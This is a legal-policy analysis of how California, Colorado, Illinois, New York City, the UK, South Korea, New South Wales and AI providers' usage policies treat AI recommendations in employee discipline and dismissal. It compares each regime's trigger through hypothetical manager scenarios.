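The change of trigger mattered most for AI advice. Under the March version, a manager who consulted an ADS before dismissing someone would have set off an investigation and a notice, even if the ADS's output was a minor factor in the decision. That version would have covered Cases C and D with little argument about the manager's state of mind. Removing the independent investigation then weakened the check in the cases still covered.

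The law no longer covers contractors, who include many of the people whose work depends most directly on software. It would not cover McNerney's example of a suspended Uber Eats driver unless the driver is legally an employee.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's announcements reflected some of these changes. When the Senate first approved the bill, his office promised "independent verification" and a ban on using workers' personal information to predict what they would do, in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). His office's announcement of final passage, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), omitted the word "independent" and the ban on predictions. But it still said that employers would need human verification when they used an ADS to "assist" in a decision, which had not been true for months.

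Other accounts also overstate the law:

- Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), published four weeks after the signing, tells employers that the reviewer must use "information outside the system." The law allows the system's own data.
- ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports a ban on "relying on AI to decide to fire someone." The ban covers only sole reliance.
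- CDF Labor Law writes that a manager "will need to review" the materials that the law gives only as examples.

An employer that follows CDF Labor Law's version will do more than the law requires, which is harmless, but an employee who relies on any of these accounts may expect an investigation that the employer doesn't have to conduct.

Politics, as well as the cuts, probably helped the bill. According to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), unions had told Newsom that a package of nine AI bills would affect their support for his expected presidential run, and they won seven of them. The narrower bill also passed the Assembly by a wider margin, 53–14, compared with 45–17 for SB 7.

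### Objections and replies

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 947 regulated low-risk software, imposed heavy compliance costs, and exposed even the smallest employers to expensive lawsuits over any misstep. The coalition sympathized with workers dismissed solely because of automated tools, but said the bill was not tailored to those cases. It also said in June that the bill undid many of the concessions in SB 7. The Assembly's privacy committee, however, considered SB 947 significantly narrower than SB 7.

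Some of these objections weakened as the bill changed. The threat of litigation became much smaller when the bill dropped workers' right to sue, a change the Business Software Alliance welcomed. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) repeated the complaint about low-risk uses after the final votes. By then, the main duties applied to a scheduling or drafting tool only if the employer relied on it to discipline or dismiss someone.

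The coalition's warning that the law would discourage tools for reducing bias deserves more attention. Employers that do not know their employees' ethnicity sometimes estimate it to test whether a system treats groups differently. SB 947 bans using an ADS to infer protected characteristics and has no exception for such tests.

The software companies' complaint about overlap is also fair. A single dismissal can fall under SB 947, the state's privacy regulations and its civil rights regulations, which all have different definitions and triggers. An employer that complies with SB 947's notice rules can skip substantially similar notices under other state laws, but businesses subject to California's privacy act must still follow that act's regulations on automated decisions.

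Supporters replied that the bill did not ban the software. McNerney said AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans." The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored the bill with the Teamsters, and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, had urged Newsom to sign it so that a human would oversee decisions affecting a worker's pay or livelihood. In a joint letter in June, the federation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups argued that human oversight would prevent mistakes and abuse while letting employers keep the productivity gains. The groups relied partly on the Resume Builder poll, which is weak evidence of how often AI decides alone.

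This is a good answer to the charge that the bill was hostile to technology, but parts of the June letter no longer describe the law. The letter praised "independent corroboration" and a ban on decisions based on predicted behavior, both of which lawmakers removed before the final vote.

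## Other US rules and the influence they require

Other US rules may still cover a dismissal in which software played too small a part to trigger SB 947, California's law on AI in discipline and dismissal. These rules differ widely in how much influence the software must have. California's civil rights regulations cover any system that "facilitates" a human decision. Illinois covers AI that employers use in discharge and discipline, and Colorado covers technology that "materially influences" the decision. California's privacy regulations apply only if the technology replaces the human. The rules with the broadest triggers tend to require the least of employers in an ordinary dismissal.

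### California's privacy regulations

In the state's privacy regulations, automated decision-making technology (ADMT) means software or other computing that draws on personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking." The word "substantially" adds less than it seems to. As Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement." A tool is therefore outside the regulations if a person is properly involved, which means that the person must:

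- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A manager who doesn't know what a "reliability score" of 38 measures fails the first condition. A manager who looks only at the score, when the employee's file is readily available, fails the second. An HR assistant who must confirm every flagged dismissal fails the third.

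The regulations don't specify how long the analysis should take or require managers to form a view before seeing the software's output. A manager who reads the file in ten minutes and agrees with the software has probably done enough to comply.

Employers that meet the three conditions avoid every duty in the ADMT rules. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), those that don't must give notice before using the technology and let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions. People can also request the output about them and an explanation of how the business used it. The duties start on January 1, 2027. They apply to demotion, suspension and termination, and protect independent contractors as well as employees, so they could cover a suspended delivery driver whom SB 947 leaves out.

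The regulations apply only to a business that has at least about $28 million in annual revenue, processes the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

California's definition covers any technology that replaces a human decision, whether or not it is AI. For that reason, the California Privacy Protection Agency rejected the suggestion that removing references to AI from its draft had created a loophole. Even a spreadsheet can qualify. An earlier draft gave the example of using one to decide who gets promoted, and although the final text omits the example, National Law Review considers it a sign of how broad the definition is meant to be.

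The definition covers a broad range of technology but only a narrow range of influence. An earlier draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking," which would have included much AI advice, but the agency later dropped those words. The final regulations, which Governor Newsom cited when he vetoed SB 7, protect an employee whose manager approves a dismissal without reading anything, but not one whose manager reads the file and is swayed by the software.

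The narrower test gives employers a strong reason to have someone examine each case. Its weakness, as with SB 947, is that employers judge their own reviews, so an employee may never learn that there was anything to question.

### California's civil rights regulations

A different state body, California's Civil Rights Council, took the opposite approach. Its regulations define an automated decision system as any computation that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, as quoted by Ogletree Deakins. The regulations took effect on October 1, 2025, and interpret the state's ban on employment discrimination, including in promotion and termination.

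The word "facilitates" sets no minimum level of influence. A system facilitates a dismissal decision whether the manager glanced at its score or copied its recommendation into the dismissal letter. The council had this breadth in mind from the start. Its 2024 statement of reasons described these systems as making decisions or facilitating human decisions in a way that affects applicants or employees.

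The regulations don't ban AI advice, require a person to check it, or entitle a dismissed employee to an explanation, so their main effect is on discrimination claims. If scoring software marks down employees who take medical leave, the employer can't avoid the regulations by showing that a manager made the final decision. The regulations don't protect an employee dismissed because of a simple data error unrelated to a protected characteristic.

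The duty to keep records may be more useful. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, while the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A score from January should therefore still exist when an employee challenges a dismissal in November.

### What "materially influence" means in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new act, SB 26-189, drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk-management programs, according to Davis Polk. The remaining duties are mostly to tell people how technology affected a decision and to let them challenge it. The act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and, unlike California's privacy regulations, has no exemption for small businesses or nonprofits.

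Colorado defines ADMT broadly, but most duties apply only when an employer uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. To meet that test, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome. For example, it might rank or score people, recommend a result or limit the options. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" don't count.

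The act also excludes some tools altogether, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. It excludes tools that people use "solely" for tasks such as drafting, translating or summarizing material, if the purpose is "human review of administrative processing." Case B, in which AI edits the wording of a finished performance review, probably fits this exclusion, but the last phrase is unclear, and an employee could argue that a performance review isn't administrative processing. The exclusion clearly doesn't apply if the tool also proposes a rating, because the manager is then not using it "solely" to draft.

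File summaries are harder to classify. A separate exclusion covers summaries for human review if the system doesn't produce a score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. Colorado's draft rules define "other inference" as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion." Unlike a dated list of complaints, a summary that calls the employee "persistently careless" contains such an inference, so a manager who relies on that summary may bring the tool within the act. Colorado's draft is clearer on this point than the European Commission's draft guidelines.

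### Dismissal, discipline and performance reviews

SB 26-189 almost certainly covers dismissal, although its definition of a consequential decision doesn't mention it. The definition covers decisions about the provision of employment or a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for it. The act protects employees as well as job applicants, and it counts a decision that "terminates" access to an opportunity as an adverse outcome. These provisions weaken the argument an employer could make that the act excludes dismissal because it refers to employment "that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship," whereas a dismissal ends one.

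The Colorado act covers only some discipline. An unpaid suspension or a demotion with a pay cut affects compensation, so it should be covered. A first written warning usually changes neither pay nor employment, and the act excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions" that don't materially influence either. It is less clear whether a final warning is covered, because the employer may have made dismissal automatic after the next mistake. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips describes the draft rules as governing AI decisions on "hiring, promotion, pay, and discipline", which goes further than the act's wording for ordinary warnings.

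A performance review is covered if it sets a bonus or a raise. Otherwise, it probably isn't a consequential decision, even when AI proposed the rating. But if the employer cites the rating six months later as a main reason for dismissal, the employee could argue that the AI's output materially influenced the dismissal. The act doesn't limit how old an output can be.

### How Colorado proposes to measure influence

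In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two tests for when an output is a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental," and not merely because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output is de minimis if it isn't a "substantial factor," which may be the case if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

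Both standards start with the same presumption. The department presumes that a score, recommendation or similar output materially influenced the decision if:

- it concerns the individual
- the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or the employer used it to screen what the decision-maker saw
- it is consistent with the outcome

Employers can rebut the presumption, but the two standards emphasize different evidence. Suppose a manager reads an AI recommendation to dismiss an employee, then spends the afternoon reviewing the employee's file and agrees. Under Standard 1, the best evidence would be a judgment recorded before the manager saw the output, but this manager recorded none. Under Standard 2, the employer has a good case if the manager understood the work, had authority to decide and found enough in the file to support dismissal.

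The state adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption in an interim draft on October 6, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The draft also lets employers rely on consistently applied cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision.

The Chamber welcomed Standard 2 but objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation." A good manager and a good tool will indeed often agree, and the rule treats their agreement as a sign of influence. But when the two conclusions match, outsiders can't distinguish influence from independent agreement, and only the employer could have kept a note of the manager's earlier view. It is therefore reasonable to put the burden on the employer, provided that the rule accepts ordinary evidence such as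 dated notes and doesn't demand proof of what the manager was thinking.

Standard 2 has its own legal weakness, because a court could find that it narrows the statute. The legislature repealed an act whose trigger was a "substantial factor" and wrote "non-de minimis" instead. Standard 2 defines "non-de minimis" as a "substantial factor," which brings back the repealed wording, though not necessarily its old meaning. Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis."

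Industry groups wanted the state to raise the threshold. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, complained that the "non-de minimis" threshold is significantly lower than California's, which requires that a tool replace human decision-making. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organizations called for stronger rules at the state's October 26 hearing. The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027.

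### What a dismissed employee in Colorado receives

A Colorado employer must give notice before using covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but a prominent public notice is enough. An employee might see a general statement on the company intranet and nothing about their own case until after the decision.

The employer then has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe, in plain language, the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also explain the employee's rights and how to request more information, such as the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of the personal data.

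The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require employers to give specific reasons, so a reference to "internal standards" wouldn't be enough. If a score was among the principal reasons, employers would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. They would have to describe what any human reviewer did. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a rejected job applicant that it gave an automated score the same weight as the interviewers' scores.

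An equivalent letter after a dismissal would give the employee far more information than SB 947's notice does, though it may arrive a month after the decision.

Employees can ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions, scores or "protected evaluations." If the system recorded approved leave as absence, the employee can have the attendance record corrected, but the act doesn't require the employer to correct a score based on it. The employee therefore also needs the right to human review.

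That review must involve a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output." The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's limits and the main factors behind it. The Chamber's submission describes the statute as requiring only a trained person with power to override. That description omits the duty to consider primary evidence and the ban on defaulting to the output, which are the requirements most likely to help a reviewer catch a mistake.

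The right has three weaknesses. It comes after the dismissal, when the employee may already have lost pay and the manager has a decision to defend. The employer only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable," so an employer that dismissed 100 people on the same day could argue that 100 thorough reviews would cost too much, even though it chose to make all those decisions at once. The act also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the original manager.

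Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give an employer 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Lawmakers gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. According to the Chamber, which wanted a delay of at least 12 months, the department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The attorney general therefore seems unlikely to take early action over a single late or vague notice. Employers must still keep records for three years, and those records could help an employee who brings a claim under another law.

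### Illinois and New York City

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through HB 3773, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The amendment explicitly covers discharge and discipline, along with hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. It bans employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on protected grounds, and requires employers to tell employees if they use AI for these decisions. It doesn't exempt AI that a manager can overrule.

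Draft Illinois rules, as quoted by National Law Review, would require employers to give notice of AI "influencing or facilitating" an employment decision. The notice would name the product, the types of decisions and jobs involved, the system's purpose and the categories of data. Employers would post it at the workplace or on an intranet or website where they usually post notices. The draft lists summarizing résumés as one such purpose, so a tool that only summarizes could require notice in Illinois but fall outside Colorado's law.

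An Illinois employee may learn from such a notice that the company uses AI in discipline, but not that AI recommended their own dismissal. Unlike Colorado's act and SB 947, the Illinois rules let workers bring claims themselves instead of waiting for the attorney general, because the rules are part of the state's discrimination law.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in screening candidates for hiring or employees for promotion. It doesn't cover dismissal. Under city rules, a tool meets this standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. Covered employers must get an independent bias audit and publish a summary of it. An employer that uses software to rank every employee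 may therefore need an audit to promote the top 5% but not to dismiss the bottom 5%.

New York also provides the best evidence of what happens when employers decide for themselves whether a tool has enough influence to be covered. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers for the required disclosures and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some don't use such tools, and others may have decided that a person has the greater say, but an outsider can't tell them apart from employers ignoring the law.

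The city department responsible for enforcement examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Colorado's law and SB 947 also leave the first judgment about influence to the employer. Colorado's presumption should make that judgment harder to manipulate, but only if someone investigates the case.

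### The same dismissal in different places

In Case C, a manager follows a chatbot's recommendation to dismiss an employee. In Case D, HR software flags the lowest-scoring 5% of employees, and a manager confirms each dismissal. The table assumes that both tools use AI, the employer is large enough for every law to apply, and no exclusion for chatbots applies.

| Rules | Case C, after reading the file | Case D, clicking through | Case D, examining each file |
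|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| California civil rights regulations | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Presumed inside | Inside | Disputed |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Outside | Outside | Outside |

California's privacy regulations and Colorado's act differ most on Case C. A manager in Los Angeles who reads the file, understands the chatbot's answer and has authority to reject it is properly involved, so the privacy regulations don't apply. This is true even if the manager was leaning toward a warning until the chatbot recommended dismissal. In Denver, that change of mind is strong evidence that the output affected the outcome, so the employer would have to describe the chatbot's role to the employee within 30 days. If the Denver manager had written a note recommending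 dismissal before opening the chatbot, the employer could probably rebut the presumption.

Case D is hardest in Colorado when the manager is careful. If the manager spends an hour on each file and finds separate reasons for every dismissal, the employer has a good argument under Standard 2 that the score was a minor factor. But the software had already narrowed the manager's choice from 2,000 people to 100. The statute lists "constraining" and "ranking" among the ways an output can affect a decision, and someone ranked just above the cut-off might have lost their job if the manager had examined everyone. The employee therefore probably has the better argument under the statute, although the draft rules favor the employer.

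An employer in Chicago has fewer questions to settle because HB 3773 applies whether the manager clicked through the names or studied them. But if the company had posted its general notice and the dismissals weren't discriminatory, it would owe the dismissed employees nothing more under that law.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

No general federal statute governs AI in employment decisions, so a dismissed employee's protection depends heavily on the state. The Trump administration wants fewer state rules. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a December 2025 executive order singled out Colorado's 2024 law as "excessive State regulation" and directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's deregulatory policy. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress create a national framework.

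Neither document changes an employer's duties under state law. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and a proposal has no effect unless Congress passes it. Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws before; in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

Court challenges are the more immediate threat to Colorado's law. In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over the state's 2024 law, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. Colorado replaced the law the following month. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that the lawsuit could still delay the replacement. But the new act omits the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care, which was one obvious target for a legal challenge.

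Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because of the lawsuit, but that is a poor reason for an employer to stop preparing. The lawsuit challenged the earlier law, and the new one imposes no duties until January. In late October the Chamber was still asking Colorado for more time to comply, which it would hardly have needed if it could rely on the suspension. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1, 2027 as the start date for both Colorado's act and California's privacy rules on ADMT.

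## How other countries treat AI that advises employers

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including Article 22's general ban on solely automated decisions, but it has since loosened that ban. On 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced the UK's Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. An employer in Leeds may now let software make most decisions about its staff if it provides certain safeguards, while an employer in Dublin still needs one of the GDPR's exceptions. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards." The new articles don't apply to earlier decisions, so someone dismissed by software in January 2026 has to rely on the old ban.

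### The UK test

The new articles cover a decision about a person if it has a legal or similarly significant effect and there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement. It only requires anyone assessing this to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

Parliament chose a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives nobody an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the outcome, and a "confirm" button would provide that opportunity. Employers must meet the stricter test, so it isn't enough that a manager could have rejected the software's output.

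The data protection regulator, the ICO, fills in the details in its draft guidance. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

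These criteria apply to each decision separately. If software flags 100 people for dismissal and HR spot-checks ten of the files, the other 90 dismissals are still automated. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, and neither does entering the data if the system then decides.

The ICO says the Act emphasises profiling because reviewers often find a profile hard to explain or challenge. A quick look at a performance score is therefore weaker evidence of human involvement than a quick look at a record of late arrivals.

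The test also covers more than dismissal. In one of the ICO's examples, software predicts a factory worker's productivity and uses the prediction to set their pay for each shift. This is an automated decision with a significant effect. The guidance doesn't settle whether a first written warning has a significant effect. Its example of a lateness warning deals only with human involvement.

### When software only applies a rule

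The ICO makes another distinction that could matter for discipline. It considers that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyzes personal information, not if it just applies a rule a person has already set. Its example of applying a rule is a payment system that rejects types of card the business has chosen not to accept.

An employer could say the same of software that sends a written warning after every third late arrival, arguing that HR made the decision because HR wrote the rule. The worker would then have none of the new safeguards, even though nobody had looked at the case or noticed that a canceled train caused the third late arrival.

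This argument conflicts with other parts of the draft. The ICO says that building a system isn't meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a real person. In the lateness example, the ICO relies on the HR manager's review to show that the warning wasn't automated. That review would hardly matter if applying a lateness rule could never be an automated decision. The argument is even weaker for software that scores performance and lists the bottom 5%, because scoring is itself an evaluation.

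### What the worker gets

If a significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement, Article 22C requires the employer to give the worker information about it. The information has to concern decisions about that worker, so a line in the staff privacy notice saying the company uses scoring software shouldn't be enough. The worker must also be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision, but the article sets no deadlines.

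The law firm Hogan Lovells warns against confusing human *involvement* with human *intervention*. Involvement takes place during the decision and helps determine whether the rules apply, while intervention is a safeguard after an automated decision. An appeal hearing two weeks after software dismissed someone is intervention. It may get the worker the job back, but the original dismissal is still an automated decision.

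Employers have less freedom if a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health. Software may not make such a decision alone unless the worker has explicitly consented to the use of the data, or the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. An employer that relies on a contract or the law must also show a substantial public interest. This restriction would probably cover an attendance score that counts sick leave, so the UK's rules for many absence-management tools remain close to the EU's.

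If a manager was meaningfully involved in the decision, the worker gets none of the four safeguards, however much the software influenced the manager. Whether a dismissal was fair is a separate question under employment law.

### Guidance, a future code and fines

The articles are in force, but the guidance on them isn't final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presents the March text as a draft for consultation. In August, the law firm Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) said the final version would appear that summer, but the ICO's *Technology* lists it as in development, with a date of "Winter 2026." On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming."

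Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice, which will follow, probably in 2027. According to Arnold & Porter, courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which isn't true of ordinary guidance. Under Article 22D, ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether a particular kind of case has meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to decide whether confirming a score on a dashboard is enough, without passing another act.

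The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It falls on the organization that uses the output to make a decision about someone, even if that organization bought the tool from a vendor. The ICO's draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) cites evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The four cases in the UK

Cases A and B are outside the new articles. In Case A, the manager only asks about policy and the law, so the chatbot makes no decisions about anyone. In Case B, the manager rates the employee before AI edits the wording.

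The dismissal that a chatbot recommended in Case C is probably outside too, provided the manager knew the file, considered it and could have chosen a warning. The employer is weakest on training, because a manager who has only used the chatbot to write emails may not understand how it reaches a recommendation or what it tends to miss, and the ICO expects the reviewer to understand both. A court might forgive that if the manager had plainly thought about the case, but would be less likely to if the manager had pasted the recommendation into a dismissal letter.

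In Case D, if the manager approves the 100 names that the software flagged without examining the files, the dismissals are automated decisions. The employer may still make them if it offers each person the safeguards, unless the scores draw on sensitive data. If the manager examines every file, the articles don't apply to the decisions.

The UK wording also helps an employer whose careful manager nearly always agrees with the software. The statutory test is whether a person was meaningfully involved, and a high rate of agreement doesn't settle that, though it is a good reason for the ICO to ask what the manager did. In the EU, dismissed employees could cite the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, but that ruling came after Brexit and doesn't bind UK courts.

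### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Its main category for uses such as hiring is "high-impact" AI. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) explains that a system belongs in this category only if it is used in a listed area and is likely to significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The second requirement depends on the system's purpose, functions and context of use. Review by a manager doesn't automatically take a system out of the category, though it might count as part of the context.

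The Act clearly covers hiring, but it is uncertain whether it covers decisions about existing staff. Baker Botts, another law firm, lists the areas in the government's guideline, and the only one about employment is "recruitment and loan screening." On a literal reading, software that recommends a dismissal isn't high-impact. Littler, a firm that advises employers, however, thinks the Act may cover employers that use tools that "materially affect individuals' rights or obligations." Dismissal affects an employee's rights at least as much as rejection affects a job applicant's, so there is a reasonable case for including it. Companies can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether a system is high-impact.

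Even if the system in Case C is high-impact, the employer may have no duties. The duties fall mainly on "AI business operators," which develop AI or provide products and services that use it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published criticism that the government's draft decree treated companies using AI in hiring as "users," with no duty even to explain how they use it. An employer that dismisses someone on a purchased tool's advice would presumably be in the same position. The operator must tell users in advance that a service relies on high-impact AI, but if the employer is the user, that notice goes to the employer, not the employee.

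Enforcement has barely begun. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from 2026. The ministry makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, but an ordinary dismissal dispute is unlikely to qualify.

### New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales treats workplace software as a safety matter. Its 2026 amendment defines a "digital work system" as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform," which covers both the chatbot in Case C and a warehouse scheduling system. Nobody has to show that the software made the decision or that a manager relied on it. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* sets out a business's main duty, which is to ensure,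 as far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of these systems doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk.

A second duty covers systems that allocate work. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), as the lower house passed it, requires businesses to consider whether such allocation leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. The upper house later amended the bill.

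These duties don't fit Case C well, because recommending a dismissal isn't allocating work and a single recommendation doesn't obviously endanger anyone's health. The general duty is more relevant to Case D. If staff know that software will flag the bottom 5% however well they all work, some may skip breaks or work unsafely to stay above the cut-off, and the employer would have to deal with that risk. But the duty concerns danger to the workforce, so it doesn't require the employer to justify a particular dismissal or explain the score behind it.

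The most unusual part of the law lets union officials with a safety entry permit require a business to help them access and inspect the relevant system if they suspect a breach of safety law. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. An official who examined the scoring software in Case D might discover the 5% cut-off, which a dismissed employee would have trouble finding out alone.

The law received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for preparing guidelines on the inspection power started then. According to SafeWork NSW, the rest will start by proclamation after it has published those guidelines. The law firm Holding Redlich writes that the main safety duties don't have to wait for the guidelines. Both may be right, if the firm is describing what the law allows and SafeWork NSW is describing what the government plans. SafeWork NSW has planned a targeted consultation,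 then a public one on a draft.

### Which trigger is most common

| Law | Trigger | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | No meaningful human involvement | Probably outside |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Area of use and seriousness of the risk | Uncertain for the vendor; employer probably has no duties |
| New South Wales safety law | Risk to workers' health and safety | System covered, but the dismissal itself probably isn't |

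Counting the EU and US rules, the most common test for whether a rule applies is how much a human was involved in the decision. The GDPR, the UK's new articles, California's privacy regulations and Quebec's privacy law all use some form of this test; Quebec's law applies to decisions based exclusively on automated processing. Under any of them, Case C will usually fall outside the rules if the manager reads the file and thinks about the chatbot's recommendation. South Korea's approach is closer to the EU AI Act's, since both are based on what a system is for, but the EU Act expressly lists termination and places duties on the employer as well as the provider.

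## When a manager asks a general-purpose chatbot

The EU AI Act classifies a tool by the purpose its provider gives it, but an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT has no single purpose. It can draft a sales email, and it can also recommend dismissing an employee whose file a manager has uploaded, as in Case C. The manager may be using a personal account that the employer doesn't know about. Whether the Act's high-risk rules cover that exchange depends largely on what the provider has written about its product, including in its usage policy. Usage policies also matter under Colorado's law.

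### When a general-purpose system is high-risk

In the general chapter of its draft guidelines, the European Commission by default treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The system is then high-risk, particularly if the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

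*AI Act Update*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), therefore suggests guardrails for what marketing and technical teams write. It covers providers whose materials contradict their contracts, but omits the draft's stricter part, under which a provider can also fall under the rules by saying nothing.

A provider could object that this stretches the Act. The Commission explains that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet it also relies on foreseeability to bring uses within that purpose. These passages are consistent only if a foreseeable use becomes misuse once the provider has clearly ruled it out. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use," and a court might decide that a provider that doesn't mention dismissals hasn't specified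 them as a use. But a narrower reading would let providers benefit from being vague about what their products are for.

### What the AI companies' policies allow

The policies of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all address employment, and none flatly forbids managers from taking a chatbot's advice on a dismissal. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review." Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions made "without human supervision" if they materially harm people's rights. Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers requires "appropriate human oversight" when an application may affect someone's employment opportunities.

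These three policies don't define how careful the person must be. "Supervision" looks like the weakest requirement, because someone can supervise a process without opening each file. A manager probably complies with all three by reading the chatbot's recommendation before deciding.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* referred to high-stakes "decisions." The current word, "actions," also includes transactions and submissions, so it more clearly covers an AI agent that files a termination form in the HR system.

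Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes further by placing extra requirements on uses that include "disciplining, suspending, or terminating a worker". Someone with the training or experience to evaluate the recommendation and the authority to change it must meaningfully review it. The user must also tell the employee that AI produced the recommendation, but need not name the model. The policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. An earlier revision, described in Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, applied the extra requirements only to consumer-facing output, which probably excluded a manager's private consultation.

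Anthropic exempts general explanations of the law, which covers Case A, and internal drafting, which covers most of Case B. It also exempts internal analysis "that is not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered." A manager in Case C might rely on that exemption, but it fits poorly when the chatbot recommended dismissal and the manager followed its advice.

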